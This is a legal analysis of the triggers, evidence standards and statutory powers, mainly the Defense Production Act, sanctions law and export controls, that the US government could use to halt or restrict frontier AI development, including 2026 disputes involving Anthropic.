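# Legal Triggers and Evidence Standards for Government Emergency Intervention in Frontier AI

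## What emergency intervention means and how law sets its trigger

Emergency intervention in frontier AI is a government's use of exceptional legal powers to halt, restrict or take over work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Each year's leading models soon become ordinary, so any law aimed at frontier AI has to define a category whose members keep changing. An emergency power lets officials act faster or go further than ordinary law allows, but only under stated conditions. Those conditions, and how strong the evidence for them must be, determine whether a government can intervene before a disaster or only after one.

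Interest in such powers rose sharply in 2026. In September, Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had called for slower progress at the frontier, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead rival companies, had backed the call. By then, a bill that would make developers keep a working means of shutdown was in a congressional committee. A month later, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that nobody had settled who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off or when anyone should order it. The law has long dealt with the question of when to intervene in other fields. Officials can evacuate a mine or impound a food shipment at short notice, and the statutes and cases behind those powers contain most of the choices that an AI law would have to make.

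### The forms intervention can take

Demanding information is the mildest form of intervention. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of American law, describes how the Commerce Department used a 2023 executive order to begin requiring developers to report their training runs, how they protected their models, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

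A government can also restrict release by barring a developer from offering a model to the public, to particular customers or to other countries. Export licensing already works this way for some chips and software. Such a restriction doesn't affect a model that the developer keeps for itself.

Halting training or internal use goes further, because it applies to systems that no outsider has used. Such an order can be simple to carry out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable", but thought that doing the same globally would be close to impossible. Unplugging also works only if the authorities know which machines are running the model. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested designing every data-centre chip to stop unless it receives a keep-alive signal from the authorities each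 minute.

Officials may also compel a company to act, for example by filling a government order first or testing a model for a particular danger. An order to act could also work as a prohibition. LawAI raises the possibility that the government might order a company to put other work ahead of a potentially dangerous model, but considers such an order unlikely and unprecedented.

The most drastic form of intervention is seizing a model's weights or the hardware that runs it. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Taking a copy therefore gives the government the model without depriving the developer of it. To stop the developer, officials would have to secure every copy or take the chips.

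Some of these measures can harm a company far more than others, so it would be odd to demand the same proof for all of them. A mistaken request for records wastes staff time and exposes some trade secrets to officials, while a mistaken seizure could put the company out of business.

### The six components of an emergency power

An emergency power has six components. The trigger is the condition that must exist before anyone may use the power. The finding is a designated official's formal determination that the condition exists, and the evidence standard sets how strong the support for that finding must be. The other three are the measures the official may order, the time limit on them, and the review through which the affected party can challenge them. The table shows all six for two American powers: ordering people out of a dangerous mine, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30*, and holding suspect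 food, in the US Food and Drug Administration's rule *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2011).

| Component | Clearing a mine | Detaining food |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent danger exists | The food is adulterated or misbranded |
| Official | A federal mine inspector | An FDA officer or qualified employee |
| Evidence standard | Not in the section itself; case law supplies it | "Reason to believe" |
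| Measures | Almost everyone must leave the danger area and stay out | Nobody may move the food |
| Time limit | None: the order stands until an inspector, a review commission or a court lifts it | 20 days, plus 10 if the agency needs them to start legal action |
| Review | A hearing, if the operator applies within 30 days | An appeal, with an informal hearing on request |

The inspector can order people out even if the operator has broken no rule and did not cause the danger. The operator gets no hearing beforehand and cannot have the order suspended while challenging it. Congress paired this severe power with a narrow trigger, imminent danger. For a hazard that is not yet an imminent danger, the same section of the U.S. Code provides a slower route. The inspector must find that existing technology cannot fix the condition and that nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining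 will not turn it into an imminent danger. The Secretary of Labor must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out.

Food detention has a looser trigger and a shorter time limit. An order expires after at most 30 days, even if the agency doesn't end it, according to the FDA's 2013 final rule, *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food*.

### What must be true, and how well an official must show it

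A legislature can change the trigger without changing the evidence standard, or the reverse, but people easily confuse the two because statutes often put both in one phrase. In "reason to believe that the food is adulterated", adulteration is what must be true, and "reason to believe" is how well the official must show it.

Congress lowered both the evidence and the degree of harm required to detain food. Under a 2002 statute, an officer needed "credible evidence or information" that food threatened serious harm or death to people or animals. Since 2011, an officer has needed only reason to believe that the food is adulterated or misbranded, which covers much food that poses no threat to life. The FDA reported that it had never used the power under the old test and expected to use it more under the new one. That doesn't prove the old test was too strict, since the agency could also request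 a recall or go straight to seizure. When commenters asked what "reason to believe" meant, the FDA declined to elaborate, saying that such decisions depend on the facts of each case.

A dispute over mining vehicles shows how an official can have good evidence and still fail to meet the trigger. In July 1990 an inspector ordered a Utah coal mine to withdraw two diesel scoops, 20-ton hauling machines whose drivers could not see along one side. In one test the driver lost sight of a person walking past for about 24 feet. The scoops had been in some 15 accidents in five years, though none caused an injury serious enough to report. The company accepted the measurements, but the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission still cancelled the order in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991). The commissioners thought the judge at the first hearing had stretched the trigger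 to cover hazards that might cause serious injury at any time in the future, when the statute required an imminent danger, one that could cause harm at any moment. The tests also left out working conditions. One of them used a parked scoop, and the mine had recently introduced brighter lights, horn signals and new parking rules.

The evidence standard can also change from one stage of a case to the next while the trigger stays the same. In *Old Ben Coal Corporation v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, Judge Perry (1975) reviewed three mine closures over accumulated coal dust. On site, the inspector had to judge whether a reasonable person with an inspector's training would expect an accident before anyone could remove the danger. At the hearings, administrative judges asked whether the evidence made an imminent danger more likely than not, and they put the burden of disproving it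 on the company, over its objection. On appeal, Perry asked only whether substantial evidence supported the outcome, and found that it did.

### The test case

Suppose a leading AI developer has trained a model but has not released it to any customers. The company's researchers use the model to write code, design experiments and help train the next model. Company records show that a round of improvements that used to take a year now takes about two months, and that the time is still shrinking. Nobody has been harmed, and the company has broken no law. A government official learns of the records and wants to know whether the law allows the government to order the company to stop. The official has only trend evidence, meaning measurements whose direction and rate of change suggest a future danger.

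A government might care about the pace of a company's research because preparations such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, repairing weak points in public computer systems and passing legislation take months or years. A developer that fits a year of progress into two months could reach a dangerous ability before that work is done. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely acknowledged routes to catastrophe: a model gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it escapes its creators' control. A model that helps build its successor might also pass on flaws that its makers have missed, with fewer people checking each step. A company that gets far enough ahead, or someone who steals its model weights, could gain an advantage that governments would struggle to counter.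 These harms are not inevitable, and the speed-up could stall for lack of chips or good ideas. Faster research might also improve medicine or the defences against these dangers.

Zhang and colleagues count an AI event as a catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and the test case has caused neither. They want action to start earlier, once a model crosses a capability threshold its developer set in advance, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. One voluntary Chinese framework they describe has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development. Those are commitments by developers. A government that wanted to enforce something similar would need a trigger based on what a model can do or how fast its abilities are growing.

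### The ladder of evidence standards

Five of the evidence standards in American law can be roughly ranked from lowest to highest. The lowest, some basis, requires the official to point to something better than a hunch. In the test case, one employee's tip about the speed-up would probably meet this standard. Reasonable belief requires specific facts that would lead a sensible person to the same view, even if that view later proves wrong. The tip and a few of the company's charts might be enough.

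The next standard is substantial evidence, which courts use to check an agency's findings of fact. It is undemanding despite its name. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a dispute over disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority described it as "more than a mere scintilla" and as evidence a reasonable mind might find adequate. The Court held that an expert's testimony can sometimes qualify even if the expert refuses to hand over the survey data behind it. By analogy, a court might uphold a finding about the AI developer based on a credible expert's account of the company's records, without the records in evidence.

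"More likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, is the default standard in American civil cases. To meet it, the official's case would have to outweigh the company's reply, which might be that the number of finished experiments in the records is a poor measure of real progress. The highest of these standards is clear and convincing evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court confined it to cases where a statute or the Constitution requires it, and to rare cases where the government takes unusual coercive action against an individual. The Court's examples include committing someone to a mental institution, ending a parent's rights and taking away citizenship. In the test case, meeting this standard might require outside experts to repeat the company's measurements and get the same result.

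The ladder is a simplification, because substantial evidence governs how a court checks someone else's decision, while the preponderance standard governs how a decision-maker reaches one. That is why both could appear in the coal-dust cases. Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on what it must prove. The official in the test case could have clear and convincing proof that research has sped up, but only a slight basis for thinking that a catastrophe will follow. That evidence is ample if the trigger is acceleration, but may not be enough if the trigger is a danger to life.

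### The two errors

A government can act on a false alarm, or it can act too late. No trigger or standard rules out both.

When the FDA estimated the cost of detaining food, it treated the main cost as the lost value of food that turns out to be fine. It assumed at most 223 detentions a year, with up to 48 per cent of them mistaken, and estimated a cost of at most $50 million a year. It weighed this against the illnesses and deaths that detention might prevent in the United States, where food-borne disease kills about 3,000 people a year. An official considering whether to halt a frontier model has no comparable history on which to base an estimate. The harms of a halt would include lost revenue and research, ground lost to domestic and foreign competitors, and perhaps a lasting reluctance among developers to keep records that could justify an order against them.

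If the government acts too late, the harm will already have happened, and some of it may be irreversible. Once copies of a model's weights have spread, no order to the developer will bring them back. Perry agreed that an inspector who finds dangerous coal dust should not have to wait for a fire, and repeated a point from an earlier case that if officials could clear a mine only when the danger was immediate, the accident would probably happen while the miners were on their way out. A halt to AI training also takes time to order and carry out, so if the law allowed one only at the last moment, the harm could likewise happen before the halt took effect.

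The harm from each of the two errors can be used to choose a standard on the ladder. Let C be the harm from acting on a false alarm, L the harm from failing to act on a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. Acting is better on average when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + L). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, or "more likely than not". This matches the U.S. Supreme Court's explanation that the default civil standard divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides. If failing to act on a real danger is nine times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, the threshold drops to one in ten.

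But L is a guess. Anyone who makes it large enough can justify a halt on the faintest suspicion, and a company can fairly object that this is no standard at all. Even hindsight may not show whether a halt was justified. The Utah scoops went back into use, with modifications, after about eight weeks, and the commissioners cancelled the order more than a year after that, but nobody can know whether the order saved a life.

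The other components of an emergency power partly solve this problem. A short time limit and a prompt hearing reduce the harm from a false alarm, which lowers C and makes a weaker standard for the first order easier to defend. A demand for information does even less harm, and the answers change p before the government has to decide on anything harsher. In the test case, an official with a tip and a few charts could probably justify asking for the rest of the records well before justifying an order to stop.

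## The Defense Production Act: what the president must find and can order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make private firms supply what the military needed. The official in the test case would probably consider it early, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule and because the government has already used it, or threatened to, with AI developers. President Biden used it to demand reports from them, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

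Most of the Act's powers depend on the phrase "national defense", whose meaning Congress has widened several times. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a critique from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces the changes. In 1950 the phrase covered military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. Critical infrastructure means physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, which here includes the economy and public health.

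Presidents of both parties have read the Act's definition of national defense broadly. Trump used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden later used it to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra thinks both went too far, since families could buy other food and other brands. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, objects that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" lets either party subsidise the industries it favours.

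### Title I: priorities and allocations

Title I contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. The priorities power lets the president make a company perform some contracts before others when the president deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Commerce Department runs a rating system for such contracts. A company must put rated orders ahead of unrated ones, and DX-rated orders ahead of DO-rated ones. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing. The allocations power lets the president decide who gets materials, services or facilities, how much and on what conditions, as far as the president thinks defence requires it.

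The president's own judgement triggers these powers. The section doesn't require an emergency, a shortage or an imminent danger, and it sets no evidence standard. The president can therefore prioritize a company's contracts without finding an imminent danger, which a mine inspector must do before clearing a mine.

Title I requires two additional findings before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material "is a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes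 them as a condition on any use of Title I.

Officials routinely use the priorities power in defence purchasing, including for software, but they have used the allocations power far less. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Accounts of later use conflict. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) reports that no administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that Trump and Biden both used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Either way, there is little precedent, and it is unclear how far the power extends.

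### Title III: money

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. As written, it requires more demanding findings than Title I. For purchases and subsidies, the president must personally determine, among other things, that the product is essential to national defence and that Title III is the most cost-effective and expedient way to make up the shortfall.

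Despite these requirements, some of the money has gone to projects that don't meet an obvious military need. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas capacity was critical to defence operations. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Energy Department relied on that determination in October to put $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The department had earlier set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants.

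Title III does not let the government stop anyone from developing AI. The government could attach conditions to Title III funding, and LawAI suggests using them to support tracking or licensing of AI work, but a developer that didn't need the money could turn it down.

### Title VII: information and voluntary agreements

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's records and premises. To use this power, the president must either consider the information necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, or want it for a study of what American industry can do for national defence.

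Section 708 allows companies to make voluntary agreements that help national defence. If the president approves an agreement, the companies have a defence against antitrust suits over actions they take under it. LawAI points out that AI developers could use such an agreement to pause training or to set a common pace for larger training runs, steps that rivals might otherwise fear to discuss. Section 708 suits a slowdown better than any other part of the Act, but an agreement binds only the companies that agree to it.

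A presidential finding under the Act can be very short. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026, Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The word "may" makes this trigger easy to meet.

### The lapsed requisition power

Congress has let four of the 1950 Act's seven titles lapse, including Title II, under which the president could requisition property for defence. Title I may allow a president to direct what a company does with its computers, but nothing left in the Act clearly allows the government to take possession of them or of a model's weights. A president who wanted to seize weights would have to find another statute, because the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman take over the steel mills without one.

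### Renewal after September 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. Congress didn't extend the 30 September 2025 expiry date until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). That extension ran to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill then moved the date to 30 September 2026.

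This time Congress acted before the deadline. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap spending law became final on 2 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*, lists the Act among the programmes the law extends. The committee's draft of the clause, in *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), only changed the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The president's powers therefore continued unchanged. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) records that on 8 October the administration announced up to $150 million more in Title III funding for oil refineries. As of 5 December, the Act was due to expire in six days.

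A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and tighten Title I. The president could use the priorities power only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared. This condition may be weaker than it looks, because the president would be the one declaring the national emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by August the Senate had no matching bill.

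### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to do so. It used a computing threshold to identify the largest models. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on training, security, red-teaming and who held the model weights, and keep this information up to date. Commerce began requiring reports by 29 January 2024. The order cited the Act without naming a section, but LawAI concludes from its wording and from later Commerce Department statements that the order relied mainly on section 705.

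Commerce had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The new duty had no end date. LawAI thought the order lawful but called this use of the section aggressive by peacetime standards and saw possible executive overreach.

Mehra argues that the order was unlawful because section 705 exists to help administer the Act, and the Act's purpose is to secure supplies that defence needs. AI was not in short supply. The order's stated reasons also included fraud, bias and the displacement of workers, which have no clear connection to defence. Mehra would accept a narrower order if it had a concrete connection to national defence, addressed a specific and identifiable threat, and served a tangible defence need. An order requiring developers to disclose security weaknesses that a foreign adversary could exploit might qualify.

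LawAI considered two common objections "legally dubious": that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI presents no national emergency. On reporting, LawAI's argument is stronger because Section 705 expressly covers studies of industry's capabilities and doesn't mention shortages or emergencies. Mehra's point about the order's mixed reasons is harder to dismiss, but a president could avoid the problem by giving fewer reasons. Nobody had sued when LawAI wrote, and after Trump revoked the order, no court had reason to settle the question.

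### The threat to Anthropic

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that prohibited using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind and that the strength of the government's case would depend on exactly what it ordered.

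The legally safest order would have been for priority access, which would have put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the same Claude they were using. Nobody seriously doubts that Title I allows this, but Hegseth wanted different terms, and priority access wouldn't have given him those.

An order to supply Claude without the contract's restrictions would have been a closer call. The government could argue that the model, its weights and its abilities would stay the same, and that the allocations power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service, and that it sold nobody an unrestricted Claude. The regulations let a company refuse a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both rules. Charlie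 Bullock, who had studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

The Pentagon would have had more trouble ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe that the Act lets them demand products a company doesn't normally make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has written that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The government's best textual argument was that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the government would have faced the major questions doctrine, which makes courts wary of finding vast powers in ambiguous statutes, and an unsettled argument that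 choices in training a model are protected speech.

Rozenshtein compared retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position because the FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in other laws.

Anthropic refused to relax its terms, and the Department excluded Claude from its supply chain under another statute. The exclusion reached the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Hegseth had called Anthropic a supply chain risk while threatening to compel it to supply the military, and Rozenshtein found the two positions hard to reconcile.

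The threat put pressure on the company regardless of how a court might eventually have ruled. Disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take days. Baker has observed that merely having a possible power available can give the government enough leverage to get a result.

### Can a production statute stop production?

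The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply more. An official who wanted a developer to stop would need a different argument, most obviously one based on the allocations power, since giving a scarce material to one user means withholding it from another. LawAI describes a version in which the Commerce Department would publish licensing requirements for AI developers and allocate chips only to companies that met them. A developer that did not meet the requirements would have trouble expanding its training runs. Because Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, the same reasoning might apply to data centres and rented computing capacity. Withholding those could interrupt runs already under way.

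The priorities power could have a similar effect without a licence. If the government placed rated orders for enough cloud computing, private training runs would have to wait. An order to put other work ahead of a dangerous model would rest on the same power.

On Mehra's reading, the Act permits little of this. Its declaration of policy, structure and repeated wording all concern keeping critical goods available. Past uses of the Act mostly fit that reading. In the pandemic, officials told companies to make masks and ventilators, and even in the meat-processing order, which Mehra thinks unlawful, they told plants to stay open. Mehra also argues that requirements that slow American AI development weaken national defence by helping competitors such as China.

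Supporters of a broader reading can reply that the definition of "national defense" now includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. Guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee, which coordinates the agencies' use of Title I, lists terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters among the dangers that priorities and allocations can protect against. If a model might soon help someone attack the power grid, keeping chips from its developer could count as protecting the grid.

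That is a decent answer about the purpose of an order, but it doesn't show that a halt is a form of allocation. When the government rationed copper, it withheld metal from some producers so that others could use it. An order that leaves a developer's chips idle allocates them to nobody. The government would have a better case if it wanted to use the capacity for defence work, such as testing models or finding weaknesses in public computer systems. Even then, it could justify taking only as much capacity as the work needed, for as long as the work lasted.

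Rationing chips across the industry would also require the stricter findings for control of the civilian market. A president could plausibly find that advanced chips are scarce and critical. The president would have a much harder time finding that the government could not otherwise meet its own need for chips if the real worry was what a developer was doing with them. An order to a single developer might avoid these findings because it would not control the general distribution of anything. An order about rented computing might also avoid them because rented computing looks more like a service than a material. But the further an order moved from rationing a scarce good, the less it would resemble anything the government has done under Title I.

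LawAI and Mehra disagree more about reporting than about a halt. LawAI dismissed the objection that the Act is about production and not restriction, but it was defending a reporting duty, which doesn't stop any work. It doubts that the government would use Title I for licensing, and notes that officials used the priorities power in the pandemic to stimulate production, not to prevent it. Mehra doesn't discuss halting a developer, but a halt based only on a trend would be hard to justify given the demand for a specific, identifiable threat. The most defensible reading is that the Act allows orders that slow a developer as a side effect of meeting some other defence need, but the case for an order meant solely to stop the work is weak.

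### The Act and the test case

To use the Act in the test case, the official must first connect the speed-up in the developer's research to national defence. The official might explain in a memorandum that faster research could produce a model able to attack critical infrastructure before anyone had prepared for it. Under the wording of Title I, this trend evidence would probably be enough, because the president need only deem an order necessary or appropriate. On Mehra's narrower view, the official would need something more specific, such as a test in which the model broke into the software that runs a power grid.

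The official would next demand the company's records under section 705. This is the official's strongest power, and it could cover future measurements as well as past ones. The company might object that the government was really gathering material for new regulations. The official could answer that one of the section's stated purposes is to study American industry's capabilities, and that the speed of AI research is such a capability.

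After obtaining the records, the government could use section 708 to invite the developer and its rivals to agree on a slower pace. The leading company would have the most to lose, so it would have little reason to agree unless it feared the same dangers or expected a harsher order if it refused.

The developer in the test case hasn't released its model to any customers. If the government ordered it to provide access to the model, perhaps so that government experts could test it, the developer could refuse on the ground that the model is an item it does not supply. This obstacle did not arise in the Anthropic dispute because the Pentagon was already a Claude customer. The Commerce Department could override the refusal, and the company would then probably take Baker's argument to court. The government could more easily defend an order for computing capacity if the company rents out capacity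 than if it uses all its machines itself.

Finally, the president could order the developer to stop. Title I would not delay the signing of the order, and the threat of prosecution might make the company obey at once. But the company's best argument in court would be that Congress never authorised such an order, and even clear and convincing proof of the speed-up would not resolve that legal question.

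All but one of these steps depend on Congress renewing the Act. Section 708 is one of the few provisions exempt from the expiry date, so if the rest of the Act lapsed on 11 December, the government could still approve an agreement to slow down but could no longer use the Act to demand the records.

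## Foreign-threat powers: sanctions law, export controls and the 2026 restriction of Anthropic's models

Sanctions law and export control law, which cover dealings with foreigners, give the government much clearer power to forbid things than the Defense Production Act, which concerns what American industry makes. Sanctions law lets a president who has declared an emergency freeze or ban transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends an item abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. In June 2026 the department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone.

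### Declaring an emergency under sanctions law

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, publishes the declaration, sends it to Congress and names the statutes the government will use. The Act doesn't define an emergency or set an evidence standard. A declaration only lets the president use powers that other statutes grant, each with its own conditions. It lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

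Presidents most often declare national emergencies to use the powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). IEEPA has its own trigger, an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president must declare an emergency about that particular threat, may use the powers only to deal with it, and must explain to Congress why it qualifies. Courts have rarely second-guessed that explanation.

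The president can then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Officials can demand records of such dealings and freeze the property for years, but they can confiscate it only in connection with armed hostilities or a foreign attack.

Congress exempted informational materials, such as books, films and news, in 1988, and later extended the exemption to every format. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption to stop the first Trump administration from banning downloads of TikTok. A chatbot's answers are arguably informational materials too. The exemption doesn't cover some material that export law controls for national security reasons, so it might not protect a model's most dangerous answers.

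### Why a domestic training run fits badly

When an American company trains a model in an American data centre, the danger is mostly domestic. To use foreign-threat powers, a president could argue that foreign spies might steal the weights or that foreign criminals might misuse the finished model. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, and the same reasoning could cover model theft. But an emergency about theft would support orders on security and foreign access much more easily than an order to stop research.

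The property requirement is just as hard to meet. The weights belong to the developer. Foreign funds own shares in some AI companies, but a shareholder doesn't normally own the company's assets. The Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked because of its owners only if sanctioned persons hold at least half of it. Chips made in Taiwan are American property once an American firm buys them outright.

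IEEPA works better when the customer is foreign. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on the national emergency over hacking to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who rent computers to train large models that could aid cyberattacks. The proposal would not have required an American developer to report training on its own machines.

### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the statute to tax imports from most of the world.

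The government had relied on the words that let a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that taxes and duties appear nowhere in IEEPA's long list of verbs. No earlier president had used the statute to impose a tariff. Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, found it odd that a president could block a country's goods entirely but not impose even a one-dollar tariff on them.

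The justices ruled only on the measure, not on whether a trade deficit is an unusual and extraordinary threat, so a president still has wide freedom to declare that AI is one. A ban on foreign dealings would also remain on fairly firm ground, since IEEPA explicitly lets the president "prohibit" them. A president who used IEEPA to license all frontier training, or to charge developers a fee, would be taking roughly the position that lost in February, by claiming a power that the text doesn't mention and that no president has used before.

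### What counts as an export

Export controls do not require a declared emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department standing authority, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

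Sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so a company can share controlled technology with them freely there.

A model's weights fit these definitions best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025 under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign staff who handle them and foreign data centres that store them.

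Remote use is much less clearly an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry relied on those opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

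The government has two ways around this. It can point to distillation, in which someone copies some of a model's abilities by training a new model on many of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can work backwards from them to source code. The government can also argue that particular answers are technology, for instance if they explain how to build a controlled cyberweapon. That is a better argument, but it supports a control only on those answers, and BIS would have to identify the controlled items they help to build.

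### Control by letter, with little review

Most export controls apply to a published list of items or parties. BIS can also write privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, with no public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent them fairly regularly to American firms selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards public rules.

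A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable or unsupported by evidence. A company can still claim that the order violates the Constitution or lies wholly outside the department's powers, but claims about powers seldom succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese textile company had to show a clear violation of a specific command in the statute, and upheld a judge's refusal to suspend the restrictions on the company.

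A judge who could not review whether the evidence was adequate might still rule on whether remote access is an export. The definition of an export is unusually important because it is one of the few things a company can contest.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity work, while Mythos had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive use. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

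At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The main order, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. The restriction covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

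The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security, which allows interim controls. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

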